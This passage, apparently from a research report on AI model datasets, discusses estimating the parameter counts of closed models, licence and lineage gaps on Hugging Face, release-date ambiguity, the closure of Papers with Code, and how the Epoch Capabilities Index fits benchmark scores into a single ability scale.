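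Extended reasoning can push an estimate the other way. DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 17.3 points higher when it reasoned before answering, enough to multiply its estimated size by 12, although its parameters were the same in both tests. Training data also affects the estimate, since a model trained on more academic text will recognise more academics. The open-weight models used for calibration include only two sizes at or above a trillion parameters, about 1 trillion and 1.6 trillion, so estimates of several trillion extrapolate well beyond the data.

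Grok-3 and Grok-4 provide one useful check at that scale. xAI disclosed 3 trillion parameters for each. Li's revised estimates are 2.1 trillion and 2.0 trillion, about a third lower, though the disclosed figure is well inside their ranges. Because the two models share a base, they amount to one test of the method.

### Memorised books

In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) aims to find a lower bound on a model's size instead of an estimate. The test uses 37 famous texts, such as *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution, which nearly every developer's training data should contain. Each query gives a model between 4 and 24 consecutive words and asks for the next one. Larger models have memorised more of these texts and get more of the words right.

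For each model, Nikolić recorded accuracy for every text and passage length, both as measured and after subtracting accuracy on four obscure recent works. That makes 444 numbers per model. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, reduces them to a single index *z*, the weighted combination on which the models differ most. Nikolić then fitted a curve to 19 dense open-weight models:

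size in billions = 41.18 × e^(0.62*z*)

The curve has an R² of 0.95. When Nikolić left out each model in turn, every prediction was within a factor of two of the true size, so Nikolić uses half the predicted size as one lower bound. A model that does significantly better across the texts than a dense model of known size is presumably larger than that model, which gives a second lower bound. Nikolić reports the higher of the two.

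Nikolić also tested 16 open-weight mixture-of-experts models and reports that all the bounds were valid, but one counts as valid only because the paper records the wrong size. The paper lists WizardLM-2 8x22B at 176 billion parameters and gives it a lower bound of 151 billion. WizardLM-2 is a fine-tuned version of Mixtral 8x22B, so its real total is about 140 billion. The bound is therefore about 8 percent too high, and the method succeeded in 15 of the 16 cases.

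These are some of the lower bounds for closed models:

| Model | Lower bound, billions |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 405 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 405 |
| GPT-5.3 | 217 |
| GPT-5.4 | 111 |
| GPT-4.1 | 111 |
| GPT-4o | 111 |

Four open-weight mixture-of-experts models with between 397 billion and 1 trillion parameters all received the same bound of 111 billion, because that is the size of one of the dense models in the comparison. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 could likewise differ in size by a factor of two or more and still share a bound. The repeated figure for OpenAI's models is therefore not enough to support Nikolić's suggestion that the company may have stopped making its models larger. The direct comparisons also cannot give a bound above 405 billion, the size of the largest dense model tested.

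The method assumes that these texts appear about equally often in each developer's training data. Nikolić shows that models largely agree on which of the 37 texts are easiest to continue, with an average rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.43 for the obscure works. This supports the assumption only partially, because a developer that trained on all the classics twice as often could produce a model with the same ranking but higher accuracy on every text, which would make it look larger. Training a model to avoid reproducing books, or specialising it in computer code, would make it look smaller.

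The two recall methods rarely contradict each other directly, because a lower bound is compatible with any larger estimate. For GPT-4o, the bound of 111 billion is consistent with both Thompson's 200 billion and the 720 billion in Li's first version. It can rule out a very small model, but it doesn't help decide between the two larger figures.

### Circular estimates and the method field

Epoch AI's reason for excluding benchmark-based compute values from studies of benchmark scores also applies to using sizes inferred from factual recall in studies of how closely recall follows size. If an analyst uses Li's line to estimate the sizes of 97 closed models and adds them to such a study, each one lies exactly on the line. If their scores are about as spread out as those of the 93 open-weight models, R² rises from 0.91 to about 0.96. The relationship looks stronger, but the added models provide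 no new evidence for it.

The same problem arises with other methods:

| Basis of the estimate | Studies that should exclude it |
|---|---|
| Price or speed | How running costs depend on size |
| Benchmark scores | How scores depend on training compute |
| Factual recall or memorised text | How much models of different sizes know |
| A typical ratio of tokens to parameters | How much data developers use per parameter |

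Recording how each model's training compute was estimated lets analysts leave out estimates that would make their analysis circular. In Epoch AI's database, the field for the estimation method can contain "Reported", "Operation counting", "Hardware", "Cost" or "Benchmarks", and a record may list more than one. An analyst studying benchmark performance can exclude the rows marked "Benchmarks", because their compute was estimated from benchmark scores, but still use them for other purposes, such as a rough count of models above a legal compute threshold.

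The filter works only if the label also reflects where the inputs came from. Suppose a compiler infers a model's size from a recall test, multiplies it by six and by the number of training tokens, and enters the method as "Operation counting". The compute estimate would pass the filter even though it depends on test scores. A separate method field for the parameter count would show that the size was inferred from a test.

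### Blank fields or marked guesses

Compilers of these datasets disagree about what to do when the evidence is very thin. Epoch AI enters speculative values when it has some basis for them, warns that they may change substantially, and otherwise leaves the field blank. Readers can't mistake a blank for a measurement. If a compiler chooses a guess partly because it fits the expected trend, a chart that includes the guess will seem to confirm that trend.

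Leaving sizes blank can also bias an analysis, because the missing models are mostly the newest and most capable ones. A trend line through the remaining models could miss a recent acceleration or slowdown among leading models.

Thompson prefers to publish a best guess for every important model, arguing that independent estimates make up for company secrecy. Disclosed values appear in regular type and estimates in italics. An italic "2T" means roughly 1 to 3 trillion parameters. Thompson bases the estimates on prices, benchmark results, the supply of chips, comparisons with open-weight models, news reports and private information from companies. Thompson's main evidence that this method works is having listed the Grok family at 3 trillion parameters months before xAI disclosed the same number.

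That is a success, but again only one, because Grok-4 reused Grok-3's base model. Outsiders cannot check the private information. Agreement between methods can also be temporary. In June 2026 Thompson's page described an estimate of about 5 trillion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 as a match for Li's 5.3 trillion, and said that such agreement raises an estimate's confidence grade. Li's figure was revised to 1.6 trillion.

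Exporting the table to a plain data file also removes the italics, so a guess looks the same as a disclosed value. Errors in the guesses can also grow. Thompson's first estimate of training tokens multiplies the estimated parameter count by a typical ratio, so compute calculated from both depends on the square of the parameter count. If the size is wrong by a factor of two, the compute is wrong by a factor of four. Separate columns for the value, its range and its method would let readers have the guesses without these risks.

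### The request to publish training compute

In *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Our World in Data, 7 December 2026), Bachler, Hannah Ritchie and Esteban Ortiz-Ospina called for AI companies to publish the compute used to train each model. They want to know how much recent progress comes from more compute and how much from better methods. Growth in compute depends on chip factories, power supplies and political decisions, all of which could slow it. Better methods face fewer such limits, so progress that came mainly from them could continue quickly and leave governments little time to react. Ritchie adds that companies already have the numbers because regulators require them.

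Competition is the reason companies give most openly for secrecy. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published measurements of how well the company's models predict text. Pachocki acknowledged that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but decided that the need for shared safety measures outweighed that concern. Two weeks later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) released the equivalent curve for Anthropic and noted that companies rarely share such data. These figures describe the result of the first stage of training, and readers cannot work out a model's size or compute from them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also offers the public a measure of how the company divides its compute among different uses, but this does not give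 a figure for each model.

Nikolić suggests another commercial motive for withholding a model's size. Size largely determines what a model costs to run, so publishing it would let customers and rivals estimate the company's profit margin. Training compute is a less direct guide to running costs because it also depends on the amount of training data.

Kevin Lacker, a reader of Ritchie's article, objected that companies count operations in different ways and that an operation on an old chip is not equivalent to one on a new chip. Published totals would be hard to compare unless each company also stated the number format and what it counted as training. The differences would probably still be much smaller than the factor of 31 that Epoch AI allows for its most speculative estimates.

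## Hugging Face model pages: licences, lineage and release dates that papers leave out

Open-weight models remove most of the guesswork about size, but their papers still omit other details. Devlin and colleagues, for example, named no licence in the BERT paper. Developers usually state the licence in a code repository or on a download page, and it may cover only part of what they release. Epoch AI records access to a model's weights and training code separately, and lists Llama 2-70B's weights as downloadable but its training code as unreleased. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) finds that the mix of licences on GitHub, where developers publish code, differs significantly from that on Hugging Face.

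A licence can also change after publication, as happened with Terraform, a program for managing servers. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 140 companies moved to an independent version within six weeks of the change. A licence field is therefore reliable only if it comes with the date on which somebody checked it.

### What a model page holds

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, downloaded information on 1.86 million models from Hugging Face. Each model has machine-readable metadata, including its task, creation date, number of downloads and tags. Some tags start with a fixed prefix, such as "license:" before the name of the licence or "base_model:finetune:" before the name of the model that the developer fine-tuned. Many models also have a model card, which is a free-text description.

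Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* is the page for a large open-weight model that a Chinese company released in 2026. Its machine-readable part includes these values:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Task | Image and text in, text out |
| Software library | Transformers |
| File format | Safetensors, 8-bit precision |
| Parameters | 2.8 trillion |
| Licence | kimi-k3.1-pro |

The parameter value is the total from the page's summary. The active parameter count is about 104 billion, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The licence tag gives only the name of Moonshot's own licence, so anyone compiling a dataset has to read the licence text to find out what it allows.

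About 67 percent of the models that Laufer and colleagues collected had a model card, and the median card had 2,073 characters, or roughly 240 words. They found that the cards of derived models were about half as long as those of the parent models, and that about 30 percent of derived models had cards with wording that suggests software wrote them. An earlier study, *What's documented in AI?* (2024), analysed 32,111 cards and found that most heavily downloaded models had one, but that some cards were much more informative than others.

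### How often the licence is missing

Most uploaders leave the licence field blank. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 159,000 models in which 32 percent specified a licence. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, collected metadata for 1,627,519 models up to April 2025 and list licence categories for 605,367 of them, or 37 percent. The share falls to 32 percent without the 81,896 models in an "unknown" category.

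Two papers quote different results from the same earlier study. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) reports that 37.8 percent of models declare a machine-readable licence, while *Don't Trust the Label* reports that 65 percent have no recognisable licence tag, which leaves 35 percent that do. The difference probably comes from vague tags such as "other", which are machine-readable but do not identify a licence.

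Pages for popular models are more complete. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, collected 2,942,466 model records and kept the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. They used a program to convert each page into a standard inventory, then counted the fields it had filled. The program found a licence for 73 percent of the models, training data for 39 percent and a link to a paper for 13.5 percent. Models with a linked paper were only slightly more likely to have a licence, at 79 percent compared with 72 percent of the rest.

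The program produced a description for almost every model, but only 211 were more than placeholder text. It also found no evaluation metric for any of the 97,940 models. This is probably a limit of the program, because some developers, including Moonshot, do put test results on their pages.

A model may be clearly labelled with a licence but not include the licence text. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked 4,077 models labelled with one of three permissive licences, including Apache-2.0. These licences require anyone who redistributes the model to keep the licence text and copyright notice. Only 171 of the models, or 4.2 percent, included the full licence text. One version of BERT had the text but named no copyright holder.

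The researchers argue that such gaps leave users unsure of their rights, though they say they are not lawyers and cannot give legal advice. The licence label is still good evidence of the terms the uploader chose, so someone compiling a dataset can record it and note separately whether the licence text is present.

### Lineage

A model's lineage is the chain of earlier models it derives from. In the *Permissive-Washing* study, 29.6 percent of 1,922,385 models had a base model listed and 7.1 percent had their training data listed. If the base-model field on Hugging Face is blank, the developer may have trained the model from scratch or may have built it from another model without listing it.

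The text of a model card can sometimes supply a missing base model. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) describes a test on 2,055 derived models that removed the structured part of each card, where a base-model field would be, and used a simple program to list the model names in the remaining text. The list included the right base model in 54.3 percent of cases, nearly always as the first name. This is useful for suggesting a base model to a person, but it misses almost half the links.

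Lineage shows how many rows in a scraped dataset are versions of the same model. Laufer and colleagues found 146 models derived from IBM's Granite 3.1, over five generations. Of the 18 made directly from it, five were fine-tuned versions and 13 were compressed copies. A scraper would record 147 models, including the original, but only the original would belong in a dataset of models trained from scratch.

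These family trees also differ from model families in the usual sense. Two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 belong to separate trees because neither was made from the other. Applying a rule such as "largest model per family" therefore requires grouping the sizes by hand or by name.

### Licences that contradict the base model's

Laufer and colleagues compared licences across 320,065 pairs of parent and derived models and found that they differed in 15 percent of cases. Some of these changes are legitimate, since a permissive licence usually lets people add stricter terms to their own version. But the most common changes went from restrictive licences towards permissive ones.

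Google's licence for its Gemma models, for example, forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include the same agreement. Derived models that switched to another licence most often chose Apache-2.0 or MIT, which have no such conditions. A program that copied the new licence tag would classify these models as unrestricted. Recording the base model's licence next to the declared one would show the conflict.

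The measured rate of licence conflicts depends heavily on how researchers define a conflict. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt and colleagues traced models into software projects and found conflicts in 35.5 percent of 362,424 links. The rate was 3.2 percent with the European Commission's table of compatible licences and 1.1 percent with a table from an earlier study.

Most of the difference comes from licences written for AI models, such as Meta's for Llama. Projects with a permissive licence that used a model with one of these account for 85 percent of the conflicts. Without them, the rate would be about 5 percent. Some of these cases may not be violations. Jewitt and colleagues note that AI licences commonly require a project to include the original terms, even if its own code has a different licence. A permissive licence on the code is therefore compatible with the model's licence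 if the project also includes those terms.

The 2026 successor, *Don't Trust the Label*, follows 232,270 routes from a training dataset through a model to an application. Of these routes, 62.3 percent included at least one item with no declared licence. Because this is a share of routes rather than models, popular items count many times. ImageNet-1K, a widely used image collection with no declared licence, was used to train 243 models and reached 1,709 applications through them. The study could only include models that declare their training data, which are a small minority on Hugging Face.

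### Access categories and "open source"

Epoch AI's access field records both whether people can download a model's weights and what they may do with them. It also distinguishes models available through an application programming interface (API) from those available only through a website or app.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights (unrestricted) | Anyone can download and use the weights | BERT |
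| Open weights (restricted use) | The licence limits some uses | Llama 2-70B |
| Open weights (non-commercial) | The licence forbids commercial use | SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct |
| API access | No download, but software can send requests | Kimi K3.1 Pro before its weight release |
| Hosted access (no API) | Use only through the developer's service | A chatbot available only on a website |
| Unreleased | No public access | The 34-billion version of Llama 2 in 2023 |

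Epoch AI's field guide lists these definitions under training code, although they describe access to the model. This looks like an editing slip, but it could lead someone to fill in the wrong column.

Llama 2-70B belongs in the "restricted" category, not "non-commercial" or "unrestricted", because most businesses can use it but must meet certain conditions. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) describes Meta's Llama licence as commercially permissive, with an acceptable use policy and a requirement to credit Meta. Under the Llama 2 version, companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model must also ask for a separate licence.

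Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, also fits the restricted category. Businesses and other large-scale users need a commercial licence, according to *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (2026). The licence for its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has a new name, so anyone compiling a dataset should read the new terms before copying K3's licence entry.

Custom licence names are also hard for software to match to known licences. *Don't Trust the Label* found 765 different licence entries and could not match 495 of them to a known licence. It excluded every route that contained an unmatched entry, about 12 percent of the total. Applying the same rule to a dataset of models could remove important models whose developers wrote their own licences.

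"Open source" is a poor value for the licence field because people use the term to mean different things. *Studying AI Act Mentions* defines an open-source model as one that people may use, modify and distribute, and whose weights, architecture and usage information are public. That definition does not mention training code or data, which other people expect from open source.

It also hides commercial terms. Global Times' *US cloud giants in talks to host China's Kimi K3* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Moonshot was seeking up to 30 percent of the revenue three American cloud companies would earn from K3-based services. Anyone can host BERT commercially without such a deal. Separate fields for weights, permitted use, training code and training data would show the difference.

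### Which date counts as the release

Kimi K3.1 Pro had at least two release dates:

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Announcement in a blog post | 23 October 2026 |
| First access through Moonshot's apps and API | 23 October 2026 |
| Weights on Hugging Face | 4 November 2026 |

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported the launch on the first date. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) gave 4 November as the promised date for the weights, and TechNode reported their release the next day.

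During the 12 days in between, sources classified the model differently. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* already called it open-weight, which described the access Moonshot had promised. According to TrustList's *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the testing company Artificial Analysis labelled it proprietary, which described the access people had at the time. A record with one access field and one date can easily pair the final status with the earlier date, which makes the weights look available 12 days too soon.

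A model's paper, weights and announcement can come out in any order. The BERT paper came out weeks before the weights, whereas DeepSeek posted V3's weights before the paper. Moonshot launched its model with a blog post, so a rule that takes the release date from the paper might have left that field blank on launch day.

The choice between announcement and weight-release dates affects estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, especially when the lag is short. Researchers usually measure the time from a closed model's release to that of the first open-weight model that matches it. If a closed model as capable as Kimi K3.1 Pro had come out on 1 October 2026, the lag would be 22 days using the announcement and 34 days using the weight release, which is 55 percent longer. If the closed model had come out on 1 April, the lags would be 205 and 217 days, a difference of 6 percent.

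Franzen's article reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro had already scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index before Moonshot released the weights. The date of first public access is best for comparing what developers can build, because both closed and open-weight models have one. The weight release date is better for studying when people could run or modify a model themselves.

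Hugging Face's creation date is a poor substitute for a model's release date. The site began recording it on 2 March 2022 and gave that date to every model already there, as Laufer and colleagues confirmed. A chart based on this field would place BERT more than three years too late, in a much larger spike than the one Epoch AI's filler dates can cause. Even for newer models, the field only shows when someone created the page. A developer can create it privately before the release, and other people can upload copies long afterwards.

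### Scraping the site or curating papers

Erfan and colleagues' collection is almost 800 times as large as Epoch AI's database, but only 3.3 percent of the models in the collection had more than 100 downloads. Heavy use doesn't guarantee quality either. *Bolo* (2026) describes a test in which many heavily downloaded models failed to run with Hugging Face's standard code.

Model counts from Hugging Face mostly measure uploads, many of which are fine-tuned or compressed versions of other models. Erfan and colleagues found 100,576 models created in 2022 and 1,145,805 in 2025, an eleven-fold rise. The 2022 figure probably includes all the older models with the filler date, so uploads may have grown even faster.

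Selecting only the pages with the fullest documentation could keep several copies of one Llama model and drop an original model with a sparse page. When Erfan and colleagues scored pages for completeness, 269 models tied for the highest score, and most were well-known language models or other people's repackaged and compressed versions of them.

Scraped collections of weight files also leave out many of the most capable models, because those models are closed and have no weights to download. Public models can disappear too, and the download study *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) covers only those that were still public when its researchers collected the data. A later scrape could therefore show fewer models from a past year than an earlier scrape.

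A scraper can quickly collect licences, base models and file details for millions of models, while Epoch AI's staff may take months to add a less prominent one. However, *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) excludes very recent uploads because their metadata is often incomplete or changing rapidly.

A sensible approach for studies of leading models is to have people choose the models and a program fetch the fields from each page. A person can then check the licence text, base model and release dates, which is manageable for a few thousand models but not for three million. Hugging Face keeps earlier versions of each page, so saving the version identifier lets other researchers see the exact version used.

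## Papers with Code and the Epoch Capabilities Index: recording benchmark results

Some developers list benchmark scores on their Hugging Face pages, but a model record with one field per benchmark is a poor place to keep them, because a model can have several scores on the same benchmark and most models haven't been tested on most benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A table with one row per model and one column per benchmark would have 6,802 cells, four-fifths of them empty.

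### One row for each result

A better arrangement is a separate table, linked to the model records, with one row for each combination of model, test and test setting. These rows cover two models that have more than one score on the same benchmark:

| Model | Benchmark | Score | Setting | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | SQuAD v1.1 | 91.8 | One model, extra training data | Devlin and colleagues |
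| BERT-Large | SQuAD v1.1 | 93.2 | Seven systems together, extra training data | Devlin and colleagues |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | GPQA Diamond | 65% | Not known in full | Anthropic |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | GPQA Diamond | 55% | No worked examples, average of 16 runs | Epoch AI |

Epoch AI keeps one table for tests it ran itself and another for scores it collected elsewhere, with a source and a link for each collected score. According to Epoch AI's *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025), the organisation also stores the prompt, the model's response and the score for every question in its own tests. It links each result to the model's record, so an analyst can combine scores with release dates and training compute.

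Each benchmark score has to link to the right variant of a model. Epoch AI tests only versions trained to follow instructions, such as Llama 3.1 405B Instruct, and not the base models. Attaching these scores to the base model's record would give the base model another version's results.

### Papers with Code

Papers with Code was for several years the best-known public collection of benchmark results. The free website linked machine learning papers to their code, datasets and scores. Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor launched it in 2018, and Facebook bought it in December 2019, according to an article by Coursera, an online course provider. Volunteers could add results from papers. The site's developers also built AxCell, a program that found result tables in papers, matched each number to its model, dataset and metric, and suggested leaderboard entries.

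Each leaderboard ranked models by their scores on one dataset. Researchers could find the best earlier result to compare their own method with, and analysts could plot record scores over time without reading every paper. Software could request the best result for each combination of task, dataset and metric, as Codesota's *Papers with Code · API* (2026) describes. But those three fields leave out the test setting, so a score from one attempt looks the same as a score from ten unless the metric's name includes the number of attempts.

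Meta closed the site on 24 or 25 July 2025. Codesota's *Papers with Code* (2026) reports that Meta gave no notice, that users first saw error messages, and that the address soon redirected to a list of trending papers on Hugging Face. Codesota runs a successor service, so it has an interest in making the closure look abrupt. But Coursera agrees on the date, and adds that the next day Hugging Face announced a partnership with Meta to replace the site.

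The closure of Papers with Code took down 9,327 leaderboards and 79,817 links between papers and code, by Codesota's count. The data survives in a final public snapshot on GitHub and a copy on Hugging Face. It is still useful for studying results up to July 2025, but a chart that ran past that date would falsely show progress stopping. Datasets that cited a leaderboard's URL as their source lost that evidence, so it is safer to cite the original paper and the table that reports the result.

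### Why one model has several scores

In October 2024 Anthropic reported that a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 65 percent on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each. Epoch AI ran the benchmark 16 times on the same model and got an average of 55 percent, with a standard error of 3 points. The gap is more than three standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

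Epoch AI believes the test settings differed, but it could not find out how. Organisations that publish scores often don't report the prompt or the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Epoch AI uses each model's default temperature and prompts the model to reason before answering, without giving it worked examples.

The required answer format can affect a model's score as much as the wording of the prompt. Epoch AI gives no credit for an answer in the wrong format, even if the model chose the right option. For this reason, Yi-34B-Chat and two Mistral models scored between 13 and 15 percent on GPQA Diamond, below the 25 percent expected from random guessing. Their scores reflect how well they follow formatting instructions more than their knowledge of science.

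The number of attempts can have an even larger effect. A model with a 50 percent chance of solving each problem will solve 87.5 percent of them if it gets three independent attempts at each and only one has to succeed (1 − 0.5³). Epoch AI averages its 16 runs, so the extra runs make the score more precise without raising it.

Tools affect the score on benchmarks that involve practical work. SWE-bench Verified, for example, tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software, and the result depends partly on the program that lets the model open files and run code. Ho and colleagues left out systems that combine a model with a program built for one benchmark, because their scores would overstate the model's general ability.

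Reasoning before answering is another such setting, and in 2026 it raised V4-Pro's score on Li's recall test by 17.3 points. The cause is clear because Li ran the test both with and without reasoning. Outsiders don't know why the scores differ in the Claude case.

Analysts who need one score per model and benchmark must choose among these results. Ho and colleagues take the highest, which favours models that people have tested in more ways. If a model's scores had a standard deviation of 3 points across settings, the best of four would on average be about 3 points above the typical score.

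### Which scores are missing

Benchmarks become less useful as models improve. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score close to the maximum, and Epoch AI finds that this usually happens within one to three years. Developers then have little reason to run it on new models, while older models often lack scores on benchmarks released after them.

Filling these gaps would not always help. Ho and colleagues point out that OpenAI's GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. Similarly, o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning. Some gaps also can't be filled, because outsiders never had access to models such as Google's PaLM.

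Averaging whatever scores are available can therefore rank models in the wrong order. A model from 2020 with 90 percent on an easy test would rank above a model from 2026 with 40 percent on a very hard one. Epoch AI also gives priority to leading models, so its results for small ones are less complete.

Developers also choose which scores to publish. Ho and colleagues searched the papers, blog posts and videos of eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek, for results on 41 benchmarks. They found scores from at least one developer for 26 of them. Of the other 15, at least 13 came out in October 2024 or later, so the developers may not have adopted them yet.

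That count is a weak measure of selective reporting, because a benchmark qualifies with a single score from one company. A company could publish a good result for one model, leave out a poor result for the next, and still count as reporting on that benchmark. Measuring selective reporting would require a table of every developer's releases, with the benchmarks that each announcement included and omitted.

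### The equation behind the index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's attempt to compare models that have taken different tests. Ho and colleagues, some of whom work at Google DeepMind, which paid for the research, describe the method. They assume that each model has one level of ability, *C*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*. The expected score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

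A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. Its expected score approaches 100 percent as its ability rises above that level and zero as its ability falls below it. The slope of this curve depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. It is steep if they are all about equally hard, because a small gain in ability then takes a model from failing most of them to passing most.

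A computer program then looks for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. It minimises the sum of the squared errors plus a small penalty for extreme values. For 179 models and 38 benchmarks there are 255 unknowns, two of which the researchers fix in advance. The program does not use release dates or training compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

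Adding 5 to every *C* and *D* would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, because the equation depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. Doubling every *C* and *D* and halving every slope would also leave them unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore have to fix two values, and they set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1.

For the public index, Epoch AI stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In the paper these models have abilities of 1.81 and 2.65, so one unit in the paper is worth about 24 points on the index. The values 130 and 150 are arbitrary, and a model scoring 150 is not 15 percent more capable than one scoring 130.

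### Three models and two tests

Suppose model A has taken only an easy test, model C only a hard one, and model B both. To keep the arithmetic simple, let both tests have a slope of 1 and let the easy test have a difficulty of 0. Rearranging the equation gives:

*C* − *D* = ln(score / (1 − score))

A scores 50 percent on the easy test, so its ability is 0. B scores 88 percent on the same test, and ln(0.88 / 0.12) is about 2, so B's ability is 2. B scores 27 percent on the hard test, which puts its ability about 1 below that test's difficulty, so the hard test has a difficulty of 3. C scores 73 percent on the hard test, which puts its ability about 1 above the difficulty, so C's ability is 4.

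| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | Not taken; predicted 5% | 0 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| C | Not taken; predicted 98% | 73% | 4 |

A and C are now on one scale, although they have no test in common. To convert the abilities into an index, an analyst could set A to 100 and B to 120, which would put C at 140.

The comparison depends heavily on B. If a different prompt had raised B's score on the easy test from 88 to 95 percent, B's ability would be 2.9 instead of 2. The hard test's difficulty would then rise to 3.9 and C's ability to 4.9, even though C had not been retested. Such errors are largest for high scores, where the curve is nearly flat.

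The estimate of C's ability also depends on the assumed slope. If the hard test had a slope of 2, B's 27 percent would imply a difficulty of 2.5, and C's ability would be 3 instead of 4. B's results fit either slope equally well, so the analyst would need another model with results on both tests to determine the slope. This is why Ho and colleagues dropped models with three or fewer benchmark results, and Epoch AI still requires at least four.

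Real data is less tidy than the example, but the equation fits it fairly well, with an R² of 0.86 across all the scores and an average of 0.81 for benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The difficulty estimates are least certain for the newest and hardest benchmarks, because few models do well on them. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are.

### Current scores and their trend

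Epoch AI published these index values from data it accessed on 1 September 2026:

| Model | Release | Index | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | 113.6 | 106.0 to 117.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
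| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

The intervals are wide for many older models. In the same data, the 34-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 scores 104.6, slightly below the 13-billion version's 105.6, but their intervals overlap almost completely, so the data are not enough to tell which model is better. The two fixed models have no intervals because Epoch AI sets their scores by definition.

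Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, has the highest score so far, at 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the previous record as 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

To measure the trend, Epoch AI uses only models that had the highest score in their group, reasoning or non-reasoning, when they came out. Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering. The top score among these models has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The top score among other models rose by 6 points a year between March 2023 and February 2025. These rates are based on 13 reasoning models and 10 others.

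For this comparison, Epoch AI classes every model up to GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, as a non-reasoning model, with seven listed exceptions, and every later model as a reasoning model. The rule misclassifies GPT-4.1, which OpenAI did not design as a reasoning model, but this does not affect the line because GPT-4.1 set no record.

Epoch AI found a smaller acceleration in an earlier analysis, which split all the record-setting models by date. Growth rose from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards, a factor of 1.9, compared with 2.3 when the models are sorted by type. The earlier analysis also used models from as far back as December 2021, and Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

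Ho and colleagues had found a similar break, also in April 2024, with growth rising from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. They tested their detection method on simulated data in which progress never accelerated, and on average it reported an acceleration in 38 percent of cases. A break in the index alone is therefore fairly weak evidence that progress accelerated.

Epoch AI also found a 40 percent acceleration in October 2024 in a separate measure, the length of tasks that AI can complete. This supports the finding, but both measures lean towards programming, mathematics and similar work that is easy to check. In its April 2026 report on the acceleration, Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

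The trend for reasoning models predicted a record of about 168 for 12 November 2026, with a 90 percent interval from 164.5 to 174.1. Fable 5.2 scored about 6 points above that prediction, which put it five months ahead of the trend and almost exactly at the top of the interval. Bogaart and colleagues call the jump notable but caution that it is a single data point.

### How much compute a given ability takes

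The index can also help to measure how quickly training methods improve. Ho and colleagues assume that ability rises with the logarithm of training compute:

*C* = *k* × ln(compute) + *b*

Here *k* is the gain from extra compute, and *b* rises as methods improve. They estimated *k* from Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, because the sizes within each family share the same methods and data. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed level of ability fell by a factor of about 6 each year:

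e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 5.9

The estimate is very uncertain. It is a factor of 4 using only Llama 2 and 20 using only Llama 3.1, and the full range runs from 1 (no improvement) to 50. It also requires records of models of several sizes from the same family, not just the largest.

### Objections and replies

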